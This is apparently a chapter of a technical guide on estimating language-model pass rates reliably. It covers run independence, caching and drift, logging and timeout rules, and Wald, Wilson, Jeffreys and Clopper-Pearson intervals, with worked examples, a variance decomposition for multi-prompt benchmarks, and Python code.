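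Evaluators usually revise the prompt and scoring rule during early trials. The International Network recommends using separate test items for this, because wording tuned on the final items can score better on them than on others. A lower pass rate on items not used for tuning indicates that this has happened. Labeling trial runs keeps them out of the final count.

The settings should also match those of the system that people will use, including its tools, temperature and reasoning level. Otherwise the evaluator may get a precise estimate for a system that nobody uses. The evaluator can't detect this mistake from the evaluation data, and it appears only later as a gap between the test score and the pass rate in use. A provider may also serve a faulty or reduced version of the model. The International Network suggests comparing a small early sample with the developer's published scores and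 investigating any large difference.

### Starting each run afresh

Runs are independent only if no run can affect a later one. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues assume independence only when each task starts in a new session with no memory of earlier ones. For a chatbot, this means starting a new conversation for every run.

Agents need more care because they change things outside the conversation. Suppose an agent successfully refunds an order in the first run. If the second run uses the same database, the agent will find that the order already has a refund. It may then fail a task it would normally pass, or do nothing and pass because the refund is already recorded. Li and colleagues avoid this by restoring the database before every attempt and giving each attempt its own tool session. When runs affect each other, first attempts often have a different pass rate from later ones, so comparing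 pass rates by position in the sequence helps detect this.

Response caching is another threat, because a cache stores the answer to a request and returns it when the same request arrives again. If a prompt has a pass rate of 0.7 and the cache supplies the same answer ten times, the evaluator will see ten passes with probability 0.7 and ten failures with probability 0.3. The ten results therefore contain no more information than one. Evaluators should switch response caching off, both in their own software and in any service between them and the model. They can usually leave prompt caching on, since it reuses only the processing of the input and the model still draws a new output.

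The clearest sign of response caching is long outputs that match word for word at a temperature well above 0. Passes and failures alone are weaker evidence. Zhou and colleagues point out that caching would make the results for each problem almost perfectly consistent, and that only Qwen-Turbo came close to this in their data. But Qwen-Turbo may simply be a consistent model, and distinguishing this from caching would require the text of its answers.

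### Changes over time

A provider's traffic, software and hardware can change over hours or days. An evaluator who collects every run in one hour estimates the pass rate for that hour. This may be enough for a quick comparison, but if people will use the system for months, the runs should be spread over several days and different times of day.

Running every prompt once, then every prompt a second time, and so on, is better than finishing all the runs of one prompt before starting the next. A temporary problem with the service then affects all prompts a little instead of ruining the results for a few. In a comparison of two models, alternating between them prevents a slow change in the service from favoring one. If each run has a timestamp, drift can be seen as a trend or a step in the pass rate over time.

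Zhou and colleagues could not make this check because they sent all five runs of each problem in a single batch job and did not know the order in which the provider processed them. Pass rates for runs labeled 1 to 5 differed by at most 0.8 points with one prompt template and 1.4 with the other, no more than chance would produce. They acknowledge that this test could not have detected drift, since the labels did not show when each run was processed. They recommend recording timestamps or deliberately interleaving the runs.

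*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) describes another check, which compares how often all the runs in a batch pass with how often they would if they were independent. Runs made together may share a condition that raises or lowers all their pass rates, and they will then all pass more often than independent runs with the same average pass rate. For example, if a prompt has a pass rate of 0.9 on half of all days and 0.7 on the other half, five runs on the same day all pass 37.9% of the time, while five independent runs at the average rate of 0.8 would all pass 32.8% of the time. Detecting a gap this small would take hundreds of batches, so in practice the check finds only strong dependence. It has to be done one prompt at a time, because differences in difficulty between prompts create the same kind of gap even when the runs are independent.

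### Logs, timeouts and refusals

The estimates assume that the evaluator has counted every run. Missing runs are rarely a random sample. Long, difficult attempts are more likely to crash, for example, so leaving out crashes can make a model look better than it is. A log should record the prompt, run number, time, model version, settings, full output and score of each run. For agents, *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) adds the budget, the length of the attempt, how it ended, and the agent's tools, memory and recovery rules.

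The simplest check is whether the log contains N × R runs for each model. Zhou and colleagues sent 16,000 requests and received 15,995 responses. All five missing responses were from GPT-4.1 on the same problem. The researchers dropped that problem for every model to keep the problem sets identical. Dropping it changed no model's pass rate by more than 0.72 points.

Evaluators also need to decide in advance how to count timeouts, refusals and outputs that the scoring software cannot read, because someone who has seen the results could pick the rule that gives the score they want. Suppose 100 runs produce 80 passes, 12 wrong answers and 8 timeouts. The pass rate is 80% if timeouts count as failures and 87% if the evaluator leaves them out. A large difference between the two rates is a warning, especially if one model times out more than another.

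How to score timeouts, refusals and unusable responses depends on the question. If a timeout leaves the user with nothing, it should normally count as a failure. A refusal is a failure in a test of helpfulness but may be a pass in a safety test. Zhou and colleagues counted responses without usable code as failures, as well as programs that exceeded LeetCode's time or memory limits. Programs over the time limit made up 7.3% of all runs. A program's speed can vary a little on LeetCode's servers, so the same code might pass once and fail once. Some of the variation they measured therefore came from the grader. Whatever the rule, the log should record these outcomes separately, as Hariri and colleagues do with refusals and formatting errors, so that others can recalculate the score.

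If a network error keeps a request from reaching the model, the evaluator can send it again under a rule set beforehand, since the model had no chance to answer. The software must not also retry runs in which the model answered and failed, because one such retry would make a prompt with a pass rate of 0.7 appear to pass 91% of the time, which is its pass@2.

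## Wilson and Jeffreys intervals for one pass rate

The simplest case is a single prompt with n independent runs and a constant pass rate p. The number of passes, x, then follows the binomial distribution, and x and n together contain all the information the results give about p. There are many ways to calculate an interval for p from these two numbers. The Wald interval, which appears in most introductory textbooks, is among the worst, particularly for models that nearly always pass. The Wilson, Jeffreys and Clopper-Pearson intervals are better, and an example where a model passes 9 of 10 runs shows how they differ.

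### The Wald interval

The Wald interval extends 1.96 estimated standard errors on either side of the observed rate:

x/n ± 1.96 × √((x/n)(1 − x/n)/n)

The 1.96 comes from the normal distribution, which has 95% of its probability within 1.96 standard deviations of the mean. Agresti and Coull (1998), in *Approximate is Better than "Exact" for Interval Estimation of Binomial Proportions*, trace the method to a book that Laplace published in 1812.

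With 9 passes in 10 runs, the estimated standard error is 0.095 and the 95% normal-approximation interval extends from 0.714 to 1.086, although no pass rate can exceed 1. With 10 passes in 10 runs, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval contains only 1, yet a model with a true pass rate of 0.9 passes ten in a row about 35% of the time.

These are not rare accidents. With 10 runs the upper end exceeds 1 after either 8 or 9 passes, and with 100 runs it does so after 97, 98 or 99. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, calculated Wald intervals for models on a 20-question test of tool use and got both kinds of failure. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the normal approximation when n is large.)

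Cutting a Wald interval off at 1 removes only impossible pass rates, so it does not change the interval's coverage, which is often poor. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated this coverage exactly for many combinations of n and p. When p is 0.5, a 95% Wald interval covers the true rate 95.1% of the time with 17 runs but only 91.9% with 40. The 40-run interval falls short even though the expected numbers of passes and failures are both 20, above the minimum of 5 or 10 that textbooks often give for using the method safely.

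For a model that fails one run in 200, the Wald interval's coverage climbs slowly to 94.5% at 591 runs and then drops to 79.2% at 592. The drop comes from samples with exactly one failure, which are common. In these samples, the interval for the failure rate ends at about 2.96/n, which is just above the true value of 0.005 at 591 runs and just below it at 592.

Wald intervals are not always too narrow. For 8 passes in 10, the Wald interval is 0.50 wide and the Wilson interval is 0.45 wide. The Wald interval's main fault is its position, because it is centered on the observed rate even when large errors are much more likely in one direction than the other.

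### Deriving the Wilson interval

The Wald method estimates one standard error from the observed rate and uses it for every candidate value of p. The Wilson method calculates a new standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), for each candidate. A candidate stays in the interval if the observed rate is within 1.96 of these standard errors from it. Statisticians call this check a score test. The example below uses an observed rate of 0.9 in 10 runs.

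| Candidate pass rate | Standard error if it were true | Distance from 0.9, in standard errors | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.158 | 2.53 | Rejected |
| 0.60 | 0.155 | 1.94 | Kept |
| 0.80 | 0.126 | 0.79 | Kept |
| 0.95 | 0.069 | 0.73 | Kept |
| 0.99 | 0.031 | 2.86 | Rejected |

The ends of the interval are the two candidates exactly 1.96 standard errors from the observed rate. Writing z for 1.96, they are the solutions of

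(x/n − p)² = z²p(1 − p)/n

Multiplying both sides by n and collecting the terms in p gives a quadratic equation:

(n + z²)p² − (2x + z²)p + x²/n = 0

The quadratic formula then gives both ends at once:

p = [x + z²/2 ± z√(x(n − x)/n + z²/4)] / (n + z²)

With z² = 3.84, the center for 9 passes in 10 is 10.92/13.84 = 0.789. The distance from the center to each end is 2.67/13.84 = 0.193, so the interval is 0.596 to 0.982. For 10 passes in 10, the upper end is exactly 1 and the lower end simplifies to n/(n + z²), which is 10/13.84 = 0.722. The Wilson interval never goes below 0 or above 1, and its width is never zero.

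The Wilson interval comes from a four-page note, *Probable Inference, the Law of Succession, and Statistical Inference* (Wilson, 1927). Edwin Bidwell Wilson was a mathematician who became professor of vital statistics at Harvard. Hunsaker and Mac Lane (1973) recount in *Edwin Bidwell Wilson* that he objected to the usual claim that the true rate has some probability of lying outside a given range, because the true rate is fixed and only the observed rate varies. An observer who has the "hard luck" to see an unusual result will draw a wrong conclusion from it. He therefore used the standard error implied by the true rate instead of the one implied by the observed rate.

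This is close to the modern confidence interval, which is usually credited to Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson's work in the 1930s. Neyman later suggested that Wilson had the idea first, but Wilson replied that he would make no such claim.

### Why the center moves toward 0.5

The Wilson interval for 9 passes in 10 extends 0.304 below the observed rate but only 0.082 above it, because results vary more when the true pass rate is closer to 0.5. With ten runs, the standard error is 0.155 if the true rate is 0.6 but only 0.031 if it is 0.99. The score test therefore rejects 0.99 but does not reject 0.6, although 0.99 is much closer to the observed 0.9.

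The center of the interval is (x + z²/2)/(n + z²), which is the pass rate the evaluator would get after adding 1.92 imaginary passes and 1.92 imaginary failures. It is also a weighted average of the observed rate and 0.5. With 10 runs, the observed rate has 72% of the weight and 0.5 has 28%. With 100 runs, the weight on 0.5 falls to less than 4%.

| Passes | Wald interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
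| 9 in 10 | 0.714 to 1.086 | 0.596 to 0.982 |
| 90 in 100 | 0.841 to 0.959 | 0.826 to 0.945 |
| 900 in 1,000 | 0.881 to 0.919 | 0.880 to 0.917 |

An evaluator can report the observed rate of 0.9 alongside the Wilson interval even though 0.9 is not at the interval's center, because the center is not necessarily the best single estimate of the pass rate.

Since z² is close to 4, Agresti and Coull proposed a shortcut that students can remember: add two passes and two failures, then use the Wald formula. For 9 passes in 10, this means 11 in 14, which gives 0.571 to 1.001. The upper end still needs cutting off at 1, but the interval has much better coverage than the ordinary Wald interval. With 10 runs, its coverage is at least 91.7% whatever the true rate.

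### Deriving the Jeffreys interval

The Jeffreys interval is a credible interval with a Beta(1/2, 1/2) prior. A Beta(a, b) distribution is defined on the range from 0 to 1, and its density is proportional to p^(a − 1) × (1 − p)^(b − 1). The Jeffreys prior density is therefore proportional to p^(−1/2) × (1 − p)^(−1/2).

The probability of x passes in n runs is proportional to p^x × (1 − p)^(n − x). Bayes' theorem tells the evaluator to multiply this by the prior, which only requires adding the exponents:

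p^(x − 1/2) × (1 − p)^(n − x − 1/2)

This is the density of Beta(x + 1/2, n − x + 1/2), apart from a constant. The prior has the same effect as half a pass and half a failure seen in advance. The Jeffreys interval runs from the 2.5% quantile of this posterior distribution to the 97.5% quantile, leaving out 2.5% of the probability at each end. (The 2.5% quantile is the value with 2.5% of the probability below it.)

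After 9 passes in 10, the posterior is Beta(9.5, 1.5) and the interval is 0.619 to 0.989. The quantiles have no simple formula, so evaluators use software or look them up. Brown and colleagues printed a table for 7 to 30 runs, partly because they expected people to avoid an interval that can't be calculated by hand.

The posterior can also be used to calculate the probability that the pass rate lies in a given range, which a confidence interval does not provide. For example, given this prior and 9 passes in 10, the probability that the pass rate exceeds 0.8 is about 77%.

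### Why use the Jeffreys prior?

A prior can be uniform on one scale but not on another, which is a problem for treating all pass rates as equally likely, though that may seem the more natural starting point. Suppose one evaluator treats all values of the pass rate p as equally likely, while a second treats all values of pass^2, the chance of two passes in a row, as equally likely. Both claim to know nothing about p, but the first gives a 50% chance that p is below 0.5, while the second gives a 25% chance, because p is below 0.5 when pass^2 is below 0.25.

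Harold Jeffreys found a rule that avoids this conflict. It makes the prior proportional to the square root of the Fisher information, which measures how well the data distinguish a value from its close neighbors. For one run, the Fisher information is 1/(p(1 − p)), and its square root gives the Beta(1/2, 1/2) shape. The rule leads to the same conclusions whether it is applied to the pass rate or to pass^2. The blog post *Confidence intervals for Bernoulli trials* traces the prior to a paper Jeffreys published in 1946.

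The Jeffreys prior is still an assumption. It puts about 41% of its probability on pass rates below 0.1 or above 0.9, compared with 20% for a uniform prior. That suits many benchmarks, where models pass some prompts almost every time and fail others almost every time. Bowyer and colleagues use the uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), which gives an interval of 0.587 to 0.977 for 9 passes in 10. The difference between this interval and the Jeffreys interval is small compared with the width of either.

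A more practical reason to choose the Jeffreys prior is that its intervals have good coverage. When Brown and colleagues averaged coverage over all possible pass rates, the Jeffreys interval's average was very close to 95% even with few runs, and slightly closer than the Wilson interval's.

### All passes or all failures

The Jeffreys method needs a special convention when every run has the same result. After 10 passes in 10 runs, the 97.5% quantile of the posterior is about 0.99995. An interval ending there would exclude 1, so if the model's true pass rate were 1, every 10-run evaluation would produce this same interval and miss the true rate.

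The usual convention is to set the upper end to 1 when x = n and the lower end to 0 when x = 0, leaving the other end unchanged. For 10 passes in 10, this gives 0.783 to 1. The interval then contains 97.5% of the posterior probability instead of 95%.

Brown and colleagues also describe a more cautious version, because a lower limit of 0.783 is rather high. A model with a true pass rate of 0.78 would pass all ten runs about 8% of the time, and the interval would miss the true rate each time that happened. Their modified interval reduces the lower limit for ten passes in ten to 0.692. It also raises the upper limit to 1 when there is only one failure, so 9 passes in 10 gives 0.619 to 1. Published intervals called "Jeffreys" may use any of these conventions, so a report should state which one it follows.

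### The Clopper-Pearson interval

The Wilson interval uses a normal approximation to the binomial distribution. Clopper and Pearson (1934), in *The use of confidence or fiducial limits*, used the binomial distribution itself, so many people call theirs the exact interval. They also published charts for finding the limits and choosing a sample size.

The lower end is the pass rate at which x or more passes would have a probability of 2.5%. For 9 passes in 10 runs, it is 0.555, the solution of 10p⁹(1 − p) + p¹⁰ = 0.025. The upper end is the rate at which x or fewer passes would have a probability of 2.5%. For the same result, it is 0.997, the solution of 1 − p¹⁰ = 0.025. After a perfect score, the upper end is 1 and the lower end solves pⁿ = 0.025. For ten runs, the lower end is 0.692, which is also used in the modified Jeffreys interval.

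| Method | 9 passes in 10 | 10 passes in 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Wald | 0.714 to 1.086 | 1 to 1 |
| Wilson | 0.596 to 0.982 | 0.722 to 1 |
| Jeffreys | 0.619 to 0.989 | 0.783 to 1 |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0.555 to 0.997 | 0.692 to 1 |

The Clopper-Pearson and Jeffreys intervals both use quantiles of beta distributions. The lower Clopper-Pearson limit is the 2.5% quantile of Beta(x, n − x + 1), and the upper limit is the 97.5% quantile of Beta(x + 1, n − x). The Jeffreys interval takes both quantiles from Beta(x + 1/2, n − x + 1/2), whose parameters are halfway between those of the other two distributions, so it is always narrower than the Clopper-Pearson interval.

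A 95% Clopper-Pearson interval has at least 95% coverage whatever the true pass rate. Its coverage is usually well above 95% because the number of passes, x, must be a whole number and the method has to allow for the least favorable case. The guarantee makes the intervals wider.

### Average coverage or guaranteed coverage

Statisticians disagree about whether the guarantee is worth its drawbacks. Strictly defined, a 95% confidence procedure must cover the true pass rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is. Agresti and Coull argue that most people who use intervals care more about how often the procedure is right across many different problems, so they averaged coverage over pass rates spread evenly between 0 and 1.

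| Runs | Wald | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 64.1% | 95.5% | 99.0% |
| 15 | 81.9% | 95.3% | 98.0% |
| 30 | 87.5% | 95.2% | 97.3% |
| 100 | 92.2% | 95.1% | 96.5% |

By this standard, the Wilson interval is clearly the best of the three. Some textbooks replace the 1.96 in the Wald formula with a larger value from the t distribution, but with five runs this raises average coverage to only 66.4%. The models someone tests may not have evenly spread pass rates, so Agresti and Coull also tried rates concentrated around 0.1 and found similar results. By symmetry, the same results apply to rates concentrated around 0.9.

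A method that does well on average can still do badly at particular pass rates. With ten runs, the two rates below are close to the worst for the Jeffreys and Wilson intervals respectively.

| True pass rate | Wald | Wilson | Jeffreys | Clopper-Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.78 | 90.6% | 95.2% | 86.9% | 99.0% |
| 0.985 | 14.0% | 86.0% | 99.1% | 99.1% |

When the true rate is 0.985, the Wilson interval contains it only if all ten runs pass, which has probability 0.985¹⁰, or 86%. With nine passes, the Wilson interval stops at 0.982, but the Jeffreys interval reaches 0.989 and still contains the true rate. When the true rate is 0.78 and all ten runs pass, the Jeffreys interval starts just above the true rate and misses it, while the Wilson interval starts well below it and contains it.

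With more runs, the range of pass rates where the Wilson interval has poor coverage gets narrower and moves closer to 1, but the lowest coverage stays at about 84%. Agresti and Coull consider this tolerable because so few pass rates are affected. Coverage falls below 90% for about 2% of all possible rates with ten runs, and for 0.2% with 100 runs. This is less reassuring for someone who tests only very reliable models, because those models' pass rates may well lie in the affected range.

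Agresti and Coull describe a simple correction for results with one failure, as do Brown and colleagues. It replaces the upper end of the Wilson interval with 1 − 0.051/n. For 9 passes in 10 runs, this raises the upper end from 0.982 to 0.995, which increases coverage at a true rate of 0.985 to 99%.

### An example with 30 runs

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) report Wilson intervals for a safety test in *Not the Same Protector*. They gave Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok a first-person account of an injury after a fight and checked, among other things, whether each response included advice to get medical care. Each model received the same account 30 times through the text interface, and all four gave this advice every time.

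A Wald interval would have implied certainty that every model always gives the advice. The Wilson interval is 0.886 to 1, so the data are compatible with a model that omits it about one time in nine. The interval is much wider for counts closer to half the runs. GPT's text responses expressed empathy in 17 of 30 runs, which gives an interval of 0.39 to 0.73.

When the user spoke through the voice interface, Grok advised medical care in 10 of 30 runs. The Wilson interval is 0.19 to 0.51, far below the interval for the text condition. The voice runs used recordings from ten speakers, and if a model responds differently to different voices, the 30 runs do not share one pass rate and the binomial formulas do not strictly apply.

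### One-sided lower bounds

Often an evaluator only needs to know how low the pass rate might be. For example, a company deciding whether to release an agent may need evidence that the agent passes at least 80% of the time. The evaluator can then report a one-sided 95% lower bound, which is designed to be at or below the true rate 95% of the time.

A two-sided interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end. A one-sided bound allows the full 5% at the lower end, so it is higher than the lower end of the two-sided interval. The Wilson bound uses the same formula with z = 1.645 and takes only the lower solution. After a perfect score, this simplifies to n/(n + 2.71). The Jeffreys bound is the 5% quantile of the posterior. The Clopper-Pearson bound is the pass rate at which x or more passes has a 5% probability. After a perfect score, this bound is 0.05^(1/n).

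| Method | Lower bound, 9 passes in 10 | Lower bound, 10 passes in 10 | Chance of 10 passes in 10 if the true rate equaled that second bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | 0.652 | 0.787 | 9.1% |
| Jeffreys | 0.669 | 0.829 | 15.4% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0.606 | 0.741 | 5.0% |

The choice of method matters more for a one-sided bound, as the last column shows. A model with a true pass rate just below 0.829 would get a perfect score about 15% of the time, and each time the Jeffreys bound would be too high, although the intended error rate was 5%. In a two-sided interval, too many errors at one end can partly cancel too few at the other. This can't happen with a one-sided bound, and Brown and colleagues warn that the skewness of the binomial distribution can cause larger errors in this case.

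For a claim such as "this model passes at least 74% of the time", the Clopper-Pearson bound is the safest choice when there are few runs and nearly all of them pass. The evaluator should decide on a one-sided bound before seeing the results, because switching to one after a two-sided interval just misses the target raises the procedure's error rate.

### From one pass to several in a row

For a single prompt, pass^k equals p^k, where p is the pass rate. The evaluator can get an interval for pass^k by raising both ends of the interval for p to the power k. Because p^k rises with p, the new interval contains p^k exactly when the original contains p, so both have the same coverage.

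For 9 passes in 10, the Wilson interval for five passes in a row runs from 0.596⁵ to 0.982⁵, or about 0.08 to 0.91.

| Passes in a row | Interval after 9 passes in 10 | Interval after 10 passes in 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.596 to 0.982 | 0.722 to 1 |
| 2 | 0.355 to 0.965 | 0.522 to 1 |
| 5 | 0.075 to 0.914 | 0.197 to 1 |
| 10 | 0.006 to 0.835 | 0.039 to 1 |

Ten runs give very little information about how often a model will succeed several times in a row. Even if all ten succeed, the data are compatible with a model that passes five runs in a row only about 20% of the time.

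After 9 passes in 10 runs, raising the observed rate to the fifth power gives a pass^5 estimate of 0.59, and the unbiased counting formula gives 0.5. Both are well inside the interval, so the choice between them matters much less than the small number of runs.

The same approach works for pass@k, because 1 − (1 − p)^k also rises with p. After 9 passes in 10, the Wilson interval for pass@5 runs from 0.989 to almost exactly 1. The evaluator can therefore be confident that at least one of five attempts will succeed, but the probability that all five will succeed remains very uncertain.

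The Jeffreys interval can be converted in the same way, and the result is still a 95% credible interval. For pass^5 after 9 passes in 10, it runs from about 0.09 to 0.95. The conversion doesn't work for the average over a benchmark, because pass^k has to be calculated for each prompt before averaging.

### Calculating the intervals in Python

The SciPy library for Python includes the Wilson and Clopper-Pearson intervals, and its Beta distribution supplies the quantiles for the Jeffreys interval.

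```python
from scipy.stats import binomtest, beta

x, n = 9, 10    # passes, runs
test = binomtest(x, n)

wilson = test.proportion_ci(confidence_level=0.95, method="wilson")
exact = test.proportion_ci(confidence_level=0.95, method="exact")

a, b = x + 0.5, n - x + 0.5
jeffreys_low = 0.0 if x == 0 else beta.ppf(0.025, a, b)
jeffreys_high = 1.0 if x == n else beta.ppf(0.975, a, b)

# One-sided 95% lower bound (Clopper-Pearson)
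one_sided = binomtest(x, n, alternative="greater")
lower_bound = one_sided.proportion_ci(
    confidence_level=0.95, method="exact").low

# Wilson interval for five passes in a row
pass5_low, pass5_high = wilson.low ** 5, wilson.high ** 5
```

SciPy's default method is "exact", which is Clopper-Pearson. It is safest to name the arguments, as above. SciPy expects the confidence level before the method, but a similar example in Bowyer and colleagues passes the method first.

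SciPy also has a "wilsoncc" option, which adds a continuity correction to allow for the count being a whole number. Agresti and Coull advise against this correction because it makes the Wilson interval about as wide as the Clopper-Pearson interval. With 15 runs, the corrected interval had an average coverage of 97.9%, compared with 98.0% for Clopper-Pearson.

### Which interval to use

The Wilson interval is a good default for routine reports of a single prompt's pass rate. Its average coverage is close to 95%, and its formula is simple enough for readers to check with a calculator. Brown and colleagues recommend either the Wilson or the Jeffreys interval for 40 runs or fewer and say the choice between them is a matter of taste. Bowyer and colleagues tested several methods on simulated data and recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one for language-model evaluations.

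The Jeffreys interval is more useful than the Wilson interval when the evaluator wants to state probabilities for the pass rate or use the posterior in a later calculation, such as the expected cost of failures. It also works better when the true rate is very close to 1 and a small number of runs includes a single failure. If every run passes, the modified Jeffreys interval is safer.

The Clopper-Pearson interval suits decisions in which an overconfident claim would have serious consequences, such as whether a system meets a safety requirement. Brown and colleagues call it "wastefully conservative" for ordinary use. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) notes that practitioners still commonly use exact intervals such as this one, even though methodologists often consider them too wide.

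For more than 40 runs, Brown and colleagues prefer adding imaginary passes and failures, because this method performs about as well as the Wilson and Jeffreys intervals and is easier to teach. Ease of teaching matters little to someone using software. The ordinary Wald interval is acceptable with hundreds of passes and hundreds of failures, but the other methods then give almost the same answer, so there is no reason to choose it.

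When there are few runs, doing more runs usually helps more than changing the interval method. For 9 passes in 10, the lower ends of the Wilson, Jeffreys and Clopper-Pearson intervals differ by at most 0.064. If the evaluator does ten more runs and again gets nine passes, the lower end of the Wilson interval rises by 0.103, from 0.596 to 0.699.

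## Why runs of many prompts cannot simply be pooled

The intervals for a single prompt assume that every run has the same pass rate. This assumption fails for a benchmark because some prompts are harder than others. Evaluators still often run N prompts R times each, count the passes among all N × R runs and put the total into the Wilson formula. The resulting interval is usually too narrow for the pass rate on new prompts and too wide for the pass rate on the benchmark's own prompts.

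Suppose a model always passes 80 of a benchmark's 100 prompts and always fails the other 20. After one run of each prompt, the Wilson interval for 80 passes in 100 is 0.711 to 0.867. After ten runs of each, pooling gives 800 passes in 1,000, and the interval narrows to 0.774 to 0.824. But the extra runs only repeated the first results, so they added no information about how the model would do on other prompts, and the wider interval is still the right one for estimating that. If the evaluator only wants the model's expected score on these 100 prompts, it is exactly 0.8, and even the narrower interval is too wide.

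### The variance of a benchmark score

Real models fall between this extreme and the opposite one, in which every prompt has the same pass rate. Two quantities show where a model lies. The between-prompt variance, B, is the variance of the pass rate p across prompts, and it is large when some prompts are much harder for the model than others. The within-prompt variance, W, is the average across prompts of p(1 − p), the variance of a single run's result, and it is large when repeated runs of the same prompt often give different results.

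The average of R independent runs of one prompt has a variance of p(1 − p)/R around that prompt's pass rate. Picking the prompt at random adds data noise, whose variance is B. The law of total variance says that the two variances add, which gives B + W/R. The benchmark score is the mean of N such averages, so if the prompts are independent draws from a population, its variance is

(B + W/R)/N

More runs per prompt reduce only the second term, while more prompts reduce both. For the fixed-benchmark target, the prompts stay the same in every repetition, so B does not contribute and the variance is W/(NR).

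The pooled formula uses m(1 − m)/(NR), where m is the average pass rate. A random run of a random prompt passes with probability m, so the variance of its outcome is m(1 − m), which equals B + W by the law of total variance. All three formulas can therefore be written with the same denominator.

| Calculation | Variance of the score |
|---|---|
| Fixed benchmark | W/(NR) |
| Pooling all runs | (B + W)/(NR) |
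| New prompts | (RB + W)/(NR) |

With R runs per prompt, the pooled formula counts the between-prompt variance B once. That variance should be counted R times for new prompts and not at all for the fixed benchmark. For new prompts, the pooled formula is therefore correct when each prompt is run once, but it understates the variance when there are more runs.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, described this split for language-model evaluations and warned against computing a pooled standard error over all the answers. Zhou and colleagues point out that the statistics are much older. Miller instead averages the runs of each prompt and treats the N averages as the data. The standard error for new prompts is then the standard deviation of those averages divided by √N, which includes both sources of variation without the evaluator having to separate them.

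In one of Miller's examples, the prompts' pass rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so B is 1/12 and W is 1/6. Running each prompt twice instead of once reduces the variance of the score by a third, and running it four times reduces it by half. No number of runs can reduce it by more than two-thirds.

Lowering the temperature doesn't avoid this limit. If the questions in that example are true-or-false, a model at temperature 0 always gives its more probable answer, so each pass rate becomes 0 or 1. W falls to zero, but B rises from 1/12 to 1/4. The variance of a single-run score stays the same, and extra runs can no longer reduce it. When the answer is a single token and the service provides token probabilities, Miller recommends using the probability of the correct token as the score. This removes W without changing the model's behavior or requiring repeated runs.

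### The intraclass correlation and the design effect

The intraclass correlation, written ρ, is the share of the total variance that comes from lasting differences between prompts:

ρ = B/(B + W)

The intraclass correlation is the correlation between two runs of the same prompt. It is 0 if every prompt has the same pass rate and 1 if the model always passes some prompts and always fails the rest.

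Dividing the new-prompt variance by the pooled variance gives (RB + W)/(B + W), which equals 1 + (R − 1)ρ. Survey statisticians call this factor the design effect. They had the same problem when they interviewed several people in one household or village, because those people tend to give similar answers. Dividing the number of runs by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent runs that would be equally informative.

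The pooled interval is too narrow for new prompts by a factor of √(1 + (R − 1)ρ). For the fixed benchmark, the correct variance is (1 − ρ) times the pooled variance, so the pooled interval is too wide by a factor of 1/√(1 − ρ).

As R grows, the effective sample size approaches a ceiling of N/ρ. With 100 prompts and a correlation of 0.5, unlimited runs are worth 200 independent runs. Unlimited repetition narrows the new-prompt interval to √ρ times its width with a single run of each prompt.

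According to *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025), the correlation depends on both how much the tasks differ in difficulty and how consistently the agent performs each one, so it describes the model and the benchmark together. A model that always fails the same half of the prompts and passes the other half has a correlation of 1, so a high value does not mean the model succeeds often. Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook chapter *Reliability* uses "reliability" for a different quantity, the share of variance due to differences between models.

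### Estimating the two variances

An evaluator needs at least two runs per prompt to separate the variance between prompts, B, from the variance within prompts, W. If each prompt is run R times and q is a prompt's observed pass rate, the estimate of W is the average over prompts of q(1 − q) × R/(R − 1). The factor R/(R − 1) is needed because a few runs tend to understate a prompt's variability. The estimate of B is the sample variance of the observed rates minus W/R, because some of the variation in those rates is due to chance.

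Suppose four prompts pass 5, 5, 3 and 0 of their five runs. Only the third has mixed results, and it contributes 0.6 × 0.4 × 5/4 = 0.3, so W is 0.3/4 = 0.075. The sample variance of the four rates is 0.223, and subtracting W/5 = 0.015 gives B = 0.208. The correlation is 0.208/0.283, or about 0.74, and the design effect is 3.9, so the 20 runs give about as much information as five independent ones. Four prompts are far too few for a trustworthy estimate, but the steps are the same for any number.

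The code below does the calculation for a table of results with one row per prompt and one column per run. It implements the Wilson formula directly because SciPy's version accepts only whole numbers.

```python
import numpy as np

# y holds 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure
N, R = y.shape
q = y.mean(axis=1)              # observed pass rate of each prompt
score = q.mean()

W = np.mean(q * (1 - q)) * R / (R - 1)
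B = max(q.var(ddof=1) - W / R, 0)
rho = B / (B + W)

# New prompts: Wilson interval with the effective sample size
z = 1.96
n = N * R / (1 + (R - 1) * rho)
x = score * n
center = (x + z**2 / 2) / (n + z**2)
half = z * np.sqrt(x * (n - x) / n + z**2 / 4) / (n + z**2)
new_prompts = (center - half, center + half)

# Fixed benchmark: run-to-run variation only
se = np.sqrt(W / (N * R))
fixed_benchmark = (score - z * se, score + z * se)
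```

The estimate of B can be negative by chance when prompts barely differ, in which case the code replaces it with zero. If every run passes, B and W are both zero and the correlation is undefined, so the cautious choice is to use N as the effective sample size.

### A worked case with 99 prompts

Suppose a model passes 396 of 495 runs, five on each of 99 prompts, and the intraclass correlation is 0.744. The score is 0.8, so the total variance, B + W, is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The between-prompt variance, B, is 74.4% of this, or 0.119, and the within-prompt variance, W, is the remaining 0.041.

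The design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.744 = 3.976, so the effective sample size is 495/3.976 ≈ 124.5. To estimate the success rate on new prompts, the evaluator uses the Wilson formula with n = 124.5 and x = 0.8 × 124.5 = 99.6. For the success rate on the fixed benchmark, the standard error is √(0.041/495) = 0.0091, and the interval is 0.8 ± 1.96 × 0.0091.

| Calculation | 95% interval | Width |
|---|---|---|
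| Fixed benchmark | 0.782 to 0.818 | 0.036 |
| Pooled Wilson | 0.763 to 0.833 | 0.070 |
| New prompts | 0.721 to 0.861 | 0.140 |

If the model must succeed at least 75% of the time, the pooled interval suggests that it meets this requirement on new prompts, but the correct interval extends well below 75%.

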